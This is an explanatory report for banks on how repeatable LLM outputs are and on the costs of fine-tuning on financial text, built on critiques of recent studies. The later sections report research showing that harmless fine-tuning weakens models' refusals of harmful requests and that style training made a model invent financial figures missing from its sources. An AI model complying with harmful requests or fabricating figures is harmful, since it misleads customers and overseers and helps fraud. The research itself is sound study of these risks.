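With batch-invariant computation, the software adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab switched it on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also made the system slower. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

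The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the method for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The slowdown remained a problem on shared servers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose output fell by 56% when one request that needed a repeatable answer joined ten ordinary ones, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

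The slowdown from making answers repeatable has since shrunk a lot. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that many fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, and that answers vary because the software chooses between routines according to the size of the batch. They fix the few values that determine this choice before the server starts. Answers then take 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. The settings have to suit the expected traffic, though. In the worst case they tested, settings tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind four times slower. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead, and reports 5.4% to 6.9% extra delay. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports building batch-invariant routines for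 its own model with very little loss of speed.

So speed is no longer a good reason for a bank that runs its own model to go without repeatability where it needs it. But repeatability is guaranteed only for one exact setup. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that splitting a model across a different number of chips can change its outputs, even with batch-invariant routines. A bank that replaces its servers may therefore be unable to reproduce last year's answers, even though the model's weights are the same.

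A bank that rents a model has much less control. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of medical records, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting on Amazon's cloud service, which also offered no way to fix the random numbers. According to the reseller OpenRouter, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the temperature setting, so a bank could believe it had switched randomness off when it hadn't. In such cases, the bank may have to rely on saved records instead of rerunning the model. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reconstructed all 44 decisions of a trading-strategy system from well-organised records, but none from the same files without that organisation.

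### The IBM study of five models

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, conclude that a model's size determines whether it can be made to give the same answer twice. They recommend models with seven or eight billion weights for regulated work, and call a model with 120 billion "non-compliant".

Five models each did three tasks. They answered questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using retrieved passages and citing their source. They turned plain questions into SQL database queries for a made-up set of accounts. They also wrote short client messages that had to include an exact legal disclaimer. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

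Khatchadourian and Franco measured how much the text varied by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one output into another and dividing by the length of the longer one. Two outputs were identical only if the result was zero. They also measured "factual drift", which occurs when two outputs cite different sources or give figures that differ by more than 5%. That margin comes from auditing practice for company accounts and would be far too wide for a customer's balance.

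The table shows the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero and, after the slash, at 0.2.

| Model | Where it ran | Questions on filings | SQL queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local machine | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
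| Mistral-Medium | IBM's cloud | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

Khatchadourian and Franco write that the 120B model reached only 12.5% consistency whatever the task or temperature, but their table gives 31.3% for SQL queries at temperature 0.2. Extra randomness is unlikely to have made the model more consistent, so the increase is probably chance, which suggests how much a percentage from 16 runs can vary.

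### Does size explain it?

A score of 100% from 16 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves report a Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind an observed percentage. When all n runs agree, the lower end of the 95% interval is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For 16 runs this is 16 / 19.84, or about 81%. A model whose true rate was 81% would still produce 16 identical outputs in a row about 3% of the time. A bank would need 381 runs, all identical, to raise the lower end to 99%. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts and server load it had tested.

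The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the two small models is far too large to be chance. The rest of the pattern is less certain. Llama, with 70 billion weights, matched the small models on two of the three tasks. On the filings it produced identical text in 12 runs out of 16. If the models were equally repeatable, a gap that large from a perfect score would still arise about one time in ten. Mistral-Medium did clearly worse on the filings, but the study gives its size only as "40B+", so the claim about very large models depends on GPT-OSS-120B alone.

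GPT-OSS differs from the other models in more than size. It is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token, and it reasons at length before it answers. Longer outputs give repeated runs more chances to choose different tokens where two are nearly tied. The serving system could also cause differences between runs. Qwen ran only on a local machine and the other four models only on IBM's cloud, so the study's "cross-provider validation" never compares the same model on both.

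*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later paper by one of the same researchers, makes that comparison, and its result fits the theory poorly. It puts Granite-3-8B in the fully repeatable group when the model ran on a local machine, but in the 50–90% group when it ran on IBM's cloud. In the 2025 study, Granite had scored 100% at temperature zero on that same cloud. The model's size was the same throughout, so something about the serving system or the test must have caused the difference.

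Khatchadourian and Franco call the inconsistency of very large models "an emergent property of model architecture". That is hard to reconcile with the Feynman experiment, in which Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing only the arithmetic. Smaller models aren't always more consistent, either. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran models three times on the same simulated market data. Where the data contained no real effect, all three conclusions matched in 80% of samples for Anthropic's Opus, 85% for OpenAI's Sol and 70% for OpenAI's Terra, but only 45% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Each figure comes from just 20 samples.

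The IBM study shows why a bank should measure repeatability on the system it will use, rather than assume that a small model will be repeatable or that a large one won't be.

### Same words, same facts or same decision?

The IBM study's character-by-character comparison would fail a model for answering "Queens, New York" once and "New York City" the next time, though both are correct birthplaces for Feynman. A bank would treat a changed figure in JPMorgan's accounts very differently from a rephrased sentence, but Khatchadourian and Franco break down factual drift only for Qwen, so a reader can't tell which of these happened with GPT-OSS-120B.

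Xin and colleagues show that a model's text can change often while its final answers rarely do. They gave a Qwen model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K at temperature zero, varying only how many problems the server handled at once. With the standard software, the text changed on 790 problems, about 60% of them, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A validator who checked only accuracy would therefore have seen almost no effect, even though the model would have failed a test for identical text on most of the problems.

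The 33 changed answers still matter. If the model were deciding on loans, a customer could get a different decision because the server was busy, even if average accuracy stayed the same. This suggests comparing only the parts of the output that have consequences, such as the decision, the amount or the source cited, and letting the other wording vary.

Research in finance and accounting has found similar results. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran three OpenAI models 50 times on each of five tasks, producing more than 3.4 million outputs. As Khatchadourian summarises their findings, yes-or-no classification was almost perfectly repeatable and complex tasks varied more, but the statistical conclusions drawn from the outputs were robust. That is enough for a researcher interested in averages, but it may not be for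 a bank that has to explain one customer's case.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers more than running the same prompt again. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), three models, all now long out of date, failed to reproduce their own labels exactly on a second run, and changing the prompt reduced agreement further for all three. Customers rarely phrase the same question in the same way, so they would still get inconsistent answers of this kind even if the bank's model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

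### When the repeated answer is wrong

*Replayable Financial Agents* extends the IBM work to agents, which look things up with software tools before they decide. In one test, agents read alerts about suspicious transactions and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate them. Khatchadourian ran each of ten alerts eight times. Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision every time on all ten, but was right on only four. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistent on nine and right on seven. A program that dismissed every alert would be perfectly repeatable, but would be right on only half of the 50 alerts in the full set.

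Khatchadourian doesn't recommend using a model that is wrong so often. He argues that repeatability has to come first, because accuracy measured on an inconsistent model can't be trusted. This is only partly right, because a bank can estimate an inconsistent model's error rate quite well by running it many times, just as it estimates how many loans will default without knowing which ones. But the bank does lose the ability to reproduce a single decision, and that ability matters more for a money-laundering alert than for a summary of a market report.

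Agents can also reach the same decision by different routes. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases about compliance alerts and faulty financial data. On average, 94–95% of the runs on a case gave the most common decision, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. This measure is strict, since it counts a differently worded note as a different route. Some differences were more substantial. In one case, Sonnet passed the problem to a person in all three runs. Two of those runs had found a record of 50 similar past cases, while the third had searched with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. An auditor who saw only the decision would not know that the evidence behind it differed between runs.

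Another experiment in *DFAH-Bench* tested two systems that judge whether a banking assistant may carry out an action, such as changing a customer's email address. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations with explicit rules, so that each had a correct verdict of allow, block or review, and tested both systems on each situation three times. Jev, a commercial classifier, gave its most common verdict for a given situation 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the language model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. But Jev's verdicts matched the rules only 54.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for DeepSeek's. Jev was wrong all three times in 46 situations, and DeepSeek was in nine.

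Some of Jev's errors would have done no harm, because it blocked actions it should have sent for review, and both verdicts stop the action. It also never approved a forbidden action, while DeepSeek did so twice. But when the evidence needed for a decision was missing, Jev approved a third of the requests and DeepSeek approved about 6%.

Khatchadourian then changed only the layout of the data that the judges received. After allowing for how much each judge's verdicts varied anyway, the change in layout altered Jev's verdicts about eight percentage points more often than DeepSeek's. The size of the gap is uncertain because missing answers prevented the formal statistical test he had planned. Still, Jev seems to have been more sensitive to formatting than DeepSeek, even though it repeated its own verdicts more consistently.

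## Which abilities does a model lose when it is trained on financial text?

Researchers have reported that models trained on financial text lose anything from almost nothing to the ability to hold a conversation. The size of the loss depends more on the training method than on the financial content. A change in a model's scores after this training is probably a real gain or loss if it is larger than the variation between identical runs.

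### Why learning one task can damage another

Suppose a bank trains a model to sort headlines, using examples that pair a headline with a short label such as "merger". Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the right labels more probable. Some of the same weights also help the model write a full explanation when a customer asks for one. No training example contains such a request, so if a shift makes explanations worse, the training error doesn't rise and training doesn't correct the damage.

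*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* (2026) gives the ideal goal of fine-tuning as the sum of two averages:

(average error on the new task) + (average error on general data)

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the error on the new task. A bank usually can't calculate the general error in full, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish the text they trained on.

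A standard approximation shows why small changes to the weights tend to do little harm. If E is the error on general data, Φ₀ the base model's weights and ΔΦ the change, then

E(Φ₀ + ΔΦ) ≈ E(Φ₀) + g·ΔΦ + ½ ΔΦᵀ H ΔΦ

Here g is the slope of the error at the base model, and H describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. Long initial training brings a model near a low point of E, where the slope is almost zero, so the last term matters most. That term grows with the square of the change, so moving the weights half as far in the same direction raises the error about a quarter as much. Even a large change adds little error in a direction where the error hardly curves.

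Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show the effect in a tiny model with two million weights. They trained it on four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits, and its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When they repeated the training, they first had the model generate examples of the tasks it had already learned, then mixed these with the new examples. This time it forgot nothing, so the model had enough room for all four tasks and had lost the earlier ones only because ordinary training included no examples of them.

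### How data, step size and spare capacity affect the loss

*EvoLM* (2025) continued the pretraining of a model with one billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens of specialised text, and the model's general scores fell gradually as the amount grew. Mixing old material into the new training is called replay. Using 8 billion of the 50 billion tokens for replay worked best, and both 1.6 billion and 16 billion did worse. *EvoLM* describes the best amount as about 5%, which matches its share of the model's original 160 billion training tokens. But 8 billion tokens is 16% of the new mix, so a bank that made replay 5% of its own training data would probably use too little.

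The subject of the new data can also matter. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on mathematics problems lowered its average general score from 66.9 to 64.2, while fine-tuning on programming examples raised general scores. The mathematics run used a low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the model forgot more when the rate was four times as high.

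Marek and colleagues confirm that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the steps the model needs to learn the new task equally well. Each further reduction also prevents less additional forgetting than the one before.

Training fewer weights protects less reliably against forgetting. Ashkboos and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting grew with the number of trained weights and steps, and in which LoRA both learned less and forgot less than full training. But when Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues at IBM, 2025) reports that LoRA can severely damage a model even with very little data and relatively few steps, and that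 adding replay and a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions almost eliminated the damage.

A model may also have little spare capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues first trained a model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss, as long as the training penalised changes in its earlier predictions. The 8B version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. The small, heavily trained models that banks can host may therefore have less spare capacity than large ones, though results from such a tiny model may not apply to them.

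Evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that they do after training on one field's text, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting increased as models grew from one to seven billion weights.

### Raw text and the loss of conversation

The clearest financial example of severe forgetting comes from Salesforce, a business software company. *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) describes FinDaP, a project that adapted the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B. The team gathered about eight billion tokens of text for continual pretraining, including material from 70 financial websites and from books, and about three million requests for fine-tuning.

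One study trained separate models on financial data, general data and a mixture, and tested each on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10. The base model scored 7.89.

| Training data | After training on raw text | After training on requests and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial only | 1.00 | 6.21 |
| General only | 1.01 | 7.32 |
| Mixture | 1.00 | 7.20 |

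All three models trained on raw text scored at or just above the lowest possible grade. General text did as much damage as financial text, so the financial content wasn't the cause. The models had learned to continue documents instead of answering requests. Even on the financial tests, they didn't beat the base model on average, which Ke and colleagues attribute to the same problem.

When the training data consisted of requests and answers, the content did matter. The model trained only on financial examples kept 79% of the base model's score, and the one trained on the mixture kept 91%. This suggests that a bank can partly protect a model's conversational ability by including ordinary requests among the financial ones.

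Ke and colleagues got better results by training on raw text and requests together, in roughly equal amounts, than by training on one after the other. They then trained the model to prefer correct solutions to exam questions for financial analysts. The finished model, Llama-Fin, scored 7.36 on MT-Bench, and its score on 90 hard exam questions rose from 34.4% to 55.6%. It also improved on five general tests of social and everyday reasoning. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with test-style questions, because the general training data included large public collections of them.

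The paper's introduction says Llama-Fin consistently beats its base model across all the capabilities tested, but the model scored lower on conversation and slightly lower on a test of financial knowledge (64.2% against 65.7%). The paper also reports improvements on 13 of 17 unfamiliar financial tasks, a figure that Salesforce repeats in its summary for businesses, but the published scores show improvements on 12.

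Some of the losses were large. On Australian credit applications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 44.6%, although on German ones it rose from 33.5% to 64.0%. A lender that tested only the German applications would have expected an improvement on the Australian ones too. On a test of predicting car insurance claims, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 35.1%. This test may be a poor measure of skill, because few drivers claim and a model that always answered "no" would probably score about 97%. But the model's behaviour still changed greatly, and the average would hide that.

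### What 200,000 headlines did to a small model

Ashkboos and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability when they trained Qwen3-8B to sort headlines. They used rank-32 LoRA for one pass over 200,000 examples (781 steps). The headlines were synthetic, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled them, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model rather than with a human analyst.

In one version of the training, the model learned only from the label. In another, it also learned from the larger model's written reasoning, which averaged 474 tokens per headline. The training error was then a weighted sum:

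error = λ × (error on the label) + (1 − λ) × (error on the reasoning)

The table gives results for one group of settings, with λ at 0.7 wherever the training included reasoning. All figures are percentages. Each is an average over three training runs with different random starting points (seeds), except the base model's figures, which are averages over three test runs.

| Test | Base model | Labels only | Labels and full reasoning | Labels and shortened reasoning |
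|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 52.7 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| IFEval | 84.3 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Headline accuracy, written answer | 77.3 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Headline accuracy, most probable label | 52.6 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

Training on labels alone kept retention at 100% or slightly above on all three general tests. The rise on GPQA is well within that test's usual variation between runs.

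Accuracy on headlines rose by about three points when the model wrote out its answer, but by about 31 points when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the 35 possible labels. The Brier score, which measures the error in those probabilities and is best at zero, fell from 0.860 to 0.254. A bank that uses these probabilities to decide which headlines staff should check would gain more than one that uses only the written answer.

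Learning from the reasoning was generally less useful than learning from labels alone. Learning from the full reasoning raised the MMLU-Pro score slightly in some runs, up to 63.9% when λ was 0.9, but the label probabilities were worse. Using separate LoRA updates for reasoning and labels brought no further improvement.

Shortening the reasoning to a target of 75% of its length made the model worse at the task it was learning, with headline accuracy falling from the base model's 77.3% to 71.4%. General knowledge held steady, so a bank that checked only for general losses would have missed this decline.

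The good retention results partly reflect how Ashkboos and colleagues chose what to report. They made 432 training runs with labels only, and gave detailed results only for the five groups of settings that beat the base model on every test, including the general ones. If the 432 runs count each of the three seeds separately, there were 144 groups. Even if training had left general ability unchanged in all of them, about one in eight, or 18 groups, would have beaten the base model on all three general tests by chance. Many of the other groups therefore probably lost some general ability or failed to improve on the headlines test, but the study doesn't give their scores.

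All five successful groups used small effective steps. The effective step is the learning rate multiplied by α/r, the constant that scales the LoRA update. It was 0.0000125 in three groups and 0.000025 in the other two. This finding fits the mathematics of small changes and is more useful to a bank than the general advice to use LoRA. The tests ran with Qwen3's step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off, so they didn't measure whether the training harmed that mode.

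### Fin-SD, or training on a model's own mistakes

Yu and Gorlla tried an even lighter kind of training, called Fin-SD, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used multi-step financial problems, such as calculating the first-year return on a block of flats. When the model got one wrong, a frozen copy of it used the correct answer to find the first wrong step in the attempt and write a short hint. They then cut the attempt off just before that step and trained the model to continue for 100 tokens as the frozen copy would if given the hint.

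Only about 25 problems were left in each round of training, because the model solved many of them and the program skipped pure arithmetic mistakes. The whole process took about 20 updates to the weights, so the model had little opportunity to forget.

The model didn't learn much either. On 238 hard problems, its accuracy averaged 72.19% over five training runs, compared with 69.16% for the base model. The gain of 3.03 points is about seven problems, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (70.0% to 74.4% after training, 66.9% to 71.5% before). Also, 22 of the test problems used formulas that had been the basis for training problems, so they weren't entirely new. Replacing every hint with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual" worked just as well, so locating the mistake may have mattered more than explaining it.

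General ability barely changed after training on financial text. Yu and Gorlla ran MMLU-Pro without its business and economics questions, and the score fell from 68.91% to 68.34%. Most of the drop came from chemistry, which fell by 5.47 points, while every other subject moved by less than two. They suggest the chemistry score fell because words such as "yield" and "concentration" have different meanings in finance and chemistry, but they didn't test this. With only one run, the drop could also be partly chance.

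The model was also tested on fourteen compliance measures from FinTrust, a financial benchmark, again in a single run. After training, five measures improved, six got worse and three stayed about the same, with no large losses. Correct answers rose from 56% to 61%, but the model also answered more of the questions that touched on private information (29%, up from 27%), which is worse. It disclosed ownership interests in 5.6% of the cases where it should have before training, and in 5.3% after. This counts as no material regression, but a bank could hardly use either version for a task that required such disclosures.

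Ordinary fine-tuning on full solutions to the same kind of problem did much worse, lowering accuracy to 62.46%, a loss of about 16 problems. This result is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, which differed widely. The model also wrote less than half as much text as before, so it may have learned to imitate short solutions and stopped doing the longer working it needed. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) also found that ordinary fine-tuning on financial data reduced financial ability.

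### A regression that came from the scoring

In the FinVector study, Khaybullina adapted a model using about 17,500 training examples from eight kinds of structured task. When classifying the tone of central-bank statements, the adapted model answered 84% correctly, up from 80%, but its macro-F1, an average score that gives each category equal weight, fell from 77.4% to 62.3%. This drop at first made the model seem much worse at the task.

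The cause was one badly formed answer out of 75. The scoring program treated it as a fourth category with a score of zero, so it divided the total by four instead of three. Using the original three categories, Khaybullina got 83.1%, which was an improvement.

A test can also miss a lost ability. In the test of choosing the right tool, every question required a calculator. Both versions scored 100% when the prompt specified the answer format, but a model that had forgotten when *not* to use a calculator would have too.

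The model's exact answers to questions about company accounts rose from 14.7% to 40.0%, but 53 of the 75 questions came from filings that also appeared in the training data. On the remaining 22, correct answers rose from two to eight. Khaybullina trained only one version of the model and didn't test its general ability, so the results can't show what it lost outside the study's eight tasks.

### Why the results differ so much

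The severe losses mostly come from training all of a model's weights on raw text. This is why Ke and colleagues' models did badly on conversation, and Capital One reports average retention of 69.7% after full continual pretraining on its documents. The mild losses come from small LoRA updates on narrow tasks, with low learning rates or very few steps. These updates change the weights less, and training on examples that contain requests doesn't teach the model to stop answering them.

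There are exceptions on both sides. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on narrow tasks severely reduced the general abilities of two models with about three billion weights. By contrast, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated models' factual knowledge with new text and found that average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original. However, that comparison uses the best version of each model. The main loss was on commonsense questions, and it was largest in the models that had learned the most new facts.

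Whether a study finds a loss also depends on what it tests. Ponnock's models still predicted general text well after training on company filings, and Ponnock suggests that the language of filings is too close to ordinary English to overwrite much of what a model has learned. But a model can still predict text well after it has stopped following instructions, so this kind of test could miss the loss that Ke and colleagues found.

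An average score can also hide which version of a model is best for a given use. In *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, Kakimoto and Yanagisawa tested a model after each of three training phases and found that scores on each benchmark peaked at a different phase. A bank that kept only the final version might discard the one best suited to its purpose.

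### Which studies resemble what banks do

Capital One's training is closest to the raw-text experiments at Salesforce, although it used about 60 times as many tokens. Few banks have that much text or would pay to train on it. The Hong Kong bank that fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reports of suspicious payments was closer to the headline and FinVector studies, because it trained on one narrow task with a fixed format. But its reports are much longer than a label, so the excellent retention in the headline study may not apply.

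Fin-SD matches the situation of a bank that can't send its data to an outside developer, but it used invented problems with a single correct numerical answer, which most customer questions don't have. All these experiments also adapted a model only once, whereas a bank may retrain the same model repeatedly as its products change.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes research in which later training weakened models' ability to work in several languages, follow instructions and state their confidence accurately. Neither the headline study nor Fin-SD reports a test of other languages, so a bank with a chatbot in English and Chinese, like the one in the Hong Kong trials, would have to run its own tests in both languages before and after training.

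## Does financial training make a model invent figures or refuse less?

General tests mostly reward a model for answering. A bank also needs a model to leave out figures the source doesn't contain and to refuse to help with fraud. Financial training examples rarely show either behaviour, so training can weaken both while other scores stay steady. In one study of a small, old model, training led to invented figures in most summaries. The evidence on refusals is more mixed, ranging from slight losses to severe ones, and at least one apparently severe loss was a scoring error.

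### Figures that weren't in the source

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model from 2023, to write in the style of company reports. They trained the first version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and lists of risks. For another version, they added about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates. They used LoRA and a single pass through the data, so the style training took only about 60 updates to the weights.

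Each model then summarised 240 short texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from US companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as a revenue figure, and the rest contained none, though some of those gave percentages. A program searched the summaries for three kinds of unsupported claim, which differ in how hard they are to detect. Overt fabrications are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Bare quantities, such as "3.3 billion", are harder to detect because they name no currency. Implied claims, such as "debt remained stable", contain no number.

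The table shows the percentage of summaries with an overt fabrication.

| Source texts | Base model | After style training | After style, question-answering and numeracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| 120 without amounts | 0.8 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| 120 with amounts | 11.7 | 69.2 | 91.7 |

The texts without amounts give the clearest result, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. The base model invented an amount in 1 of 120 summaries, and after style training it did so in 116.

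One of these texts, from Nvidia's annual report, gave a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no amounts. The base model repeated the percentage correctly. The model with style training gave the rise as 13% and added revenue of USD 1.3 billion, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the source.

Li and Liu call this "template injection", meaning that the model inserts memorised figures regardless of what the source contains. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of all summaries after style training, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% after the additional training. Neither figure appeared in any of the base model's summaries.

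This is plausible because if the example answers regularly follow "operating cash flow of USD" with a number, the model learns to write a number there. Li and Liu included no examples that showed when to leave a figure out, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from making one up. However, they didn't trace the stock figures to particular training examples, so they haven't confirmed where the figures came from.

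An automatic quality score out of 5, averaged over ten inputs per task, rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for risks. For summaries it fell from 4.7 to 1.6, even though the training examples included summaries, and a bank that tested only key points and risks would have missed that drop.

### How strong is the evidence on invented figures?

The true gap between the base model and the adapted versions is probably larger than the table shows. The program flagged 15 of the base model's 240 summaries (6.3%, not the 5.4% that Li and Liu give). Of these, 14 came from real reports that contained amounts, and Li and Liu say the program mistook correctly copied amounts for invented ones. Two people also checked a sample by hand. Where they agreed, the program had missed one of 88 overt fabrications and raised seven false alarms, at least six of them on the base model's summaries.

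The evidence that numeracy training increases fabrication is weaker. On texts without amounts, the version with numeracy training invented amounts slightly less often than the version with style training alone. The overall rise from 82.5% to 90.8% comes entirely from texts that contain amounts, where the program can also flag amounts that were copied correctly.

Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 style examples to check whether the amount of extra data, rather than its content, caused the fabrication. Its overt fabrication rate was 64.6%, which seems to show that the added questions and calculations were the cause. But on synthetic texts this version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this lowered its rate, but they wrongly treat the 26-point gap to 90.8% as unaffected, since an artificially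 low rate makes the gap wider.

The paper's abstract also overstates its results. It puts the rate after numeracy training at 98%, but the body gives 90.8%. It also says training made all three kinds of unsupported claim more common, but the program found implied claims most often in the base model's summaries, at 17.9% compared with 3.8% after style training, mainly because it flagged faithful paraphrases. The program's counts of bare quantities are unreliable too, since it missed nearly half of those that the human checkers agreed on.

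A bank shouldn't expect its own model to invent figures 80% or 90% of the time. Li and Liu tested one old model with seven billion weights, and their synthetic training examples had a uniform structure that was easy to memorise. Their learning rate was 0.0002, so if α/r was 1 or more, as is usual with LoRA, the effective step was at least eight times as large as in the headline experiments that preserved general ability. Newer models may invent figures less often, and training examples that leave out missing figures may prevent the problem, but the study tested neither possibility. It shows that a short, cheap training run on harmless financial text can make a model invent figures.

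### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train general models to refuse requests such as one to forge a payslip for a loan application. A bank's own training examples usually contain no requests like that, so they don't reinforce refusal.

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose examples partly removed models' refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe later work that found the same effect in a Llama 2 chat model after training on GSM8K. They also cite evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. Financial training data often contains all of these.

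More recent studies disagree about the size of the loss. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) trained all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless examples, chosen to conflict as little as possible with the model's safety training. The resulting models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests.

Much seems to depend on which examples the model is trained on. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on different groups of 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful questions after training on one group and to less than 3% after training on another. They had sorted the examples by how much they expected each to make the model less safe, so groups chosen at random would differ less. Even so, two banks could use the same method and the same amount of harmless data and end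 up with models that differ greatly in safety.

### What financial training did to three small models

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found smaller losses after adapting three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights to healthcare, legal or financial text. It compared four training methods on clean and deliberately corrupted data, with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 216 runs. The financial data came from public collections of question-answer pairs and sentences labelled by tone.

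Paramkusham measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers among the options. To measure refusals, Paramkusham gave each model 200 plainly worded harmful requests and counted the replies without a refusal phrase. The table shows the results before and after ordinary LoRA training on clean financial data, averaged over the three seeds.

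| Model | Truthfulness, before | Truthfulness, after | Harmful requests not refused, before | Harmful requests not refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.475 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.355 | 100% | 99.8% |

Gemma's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA fell by 0.056 to 0.069, or 10–13%, after financial and healthcare training with clean and corrupted data. Llama's rose by about 0.02 after the same financial training, so a bank can't assume that a result for one base model will hold for another. TruthfulQA tests general misconceptions, so it is weak evidence of whether a model will state a customer's balance correctly.

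Refusals weakened only modestly after training. Gemma and Llama complied more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, field and data condition, by 3.3 percentage points on average. After clean financial training, Gemma complied with about nine requests out of 200 instead of three. TinyLlama refused nothing even before training, so training could not reduce its refusals.

In the corrupted data, 60% of the examples contained misleading statements, and some also had wrong labels. The corruption made no consistent difference to either test. Paramkusham did no formal significance tests, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

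### A collapse caused by an apostrophe

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported a far more alarming result. After Llama 3.2 1B was trained on legal text, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse appeared to rise from 13.0% to 70.2%.

The fault was in the scoring program. It searched the first 600 characters of each reply for 24 refusal phrases, some of which contained an apostrophe, such as "I can't". The program's phrases used the straight apostrophe ('), but the model often wrote the curly one (’). The program treated these as different characters, so it counted a clear refusal as compliance.

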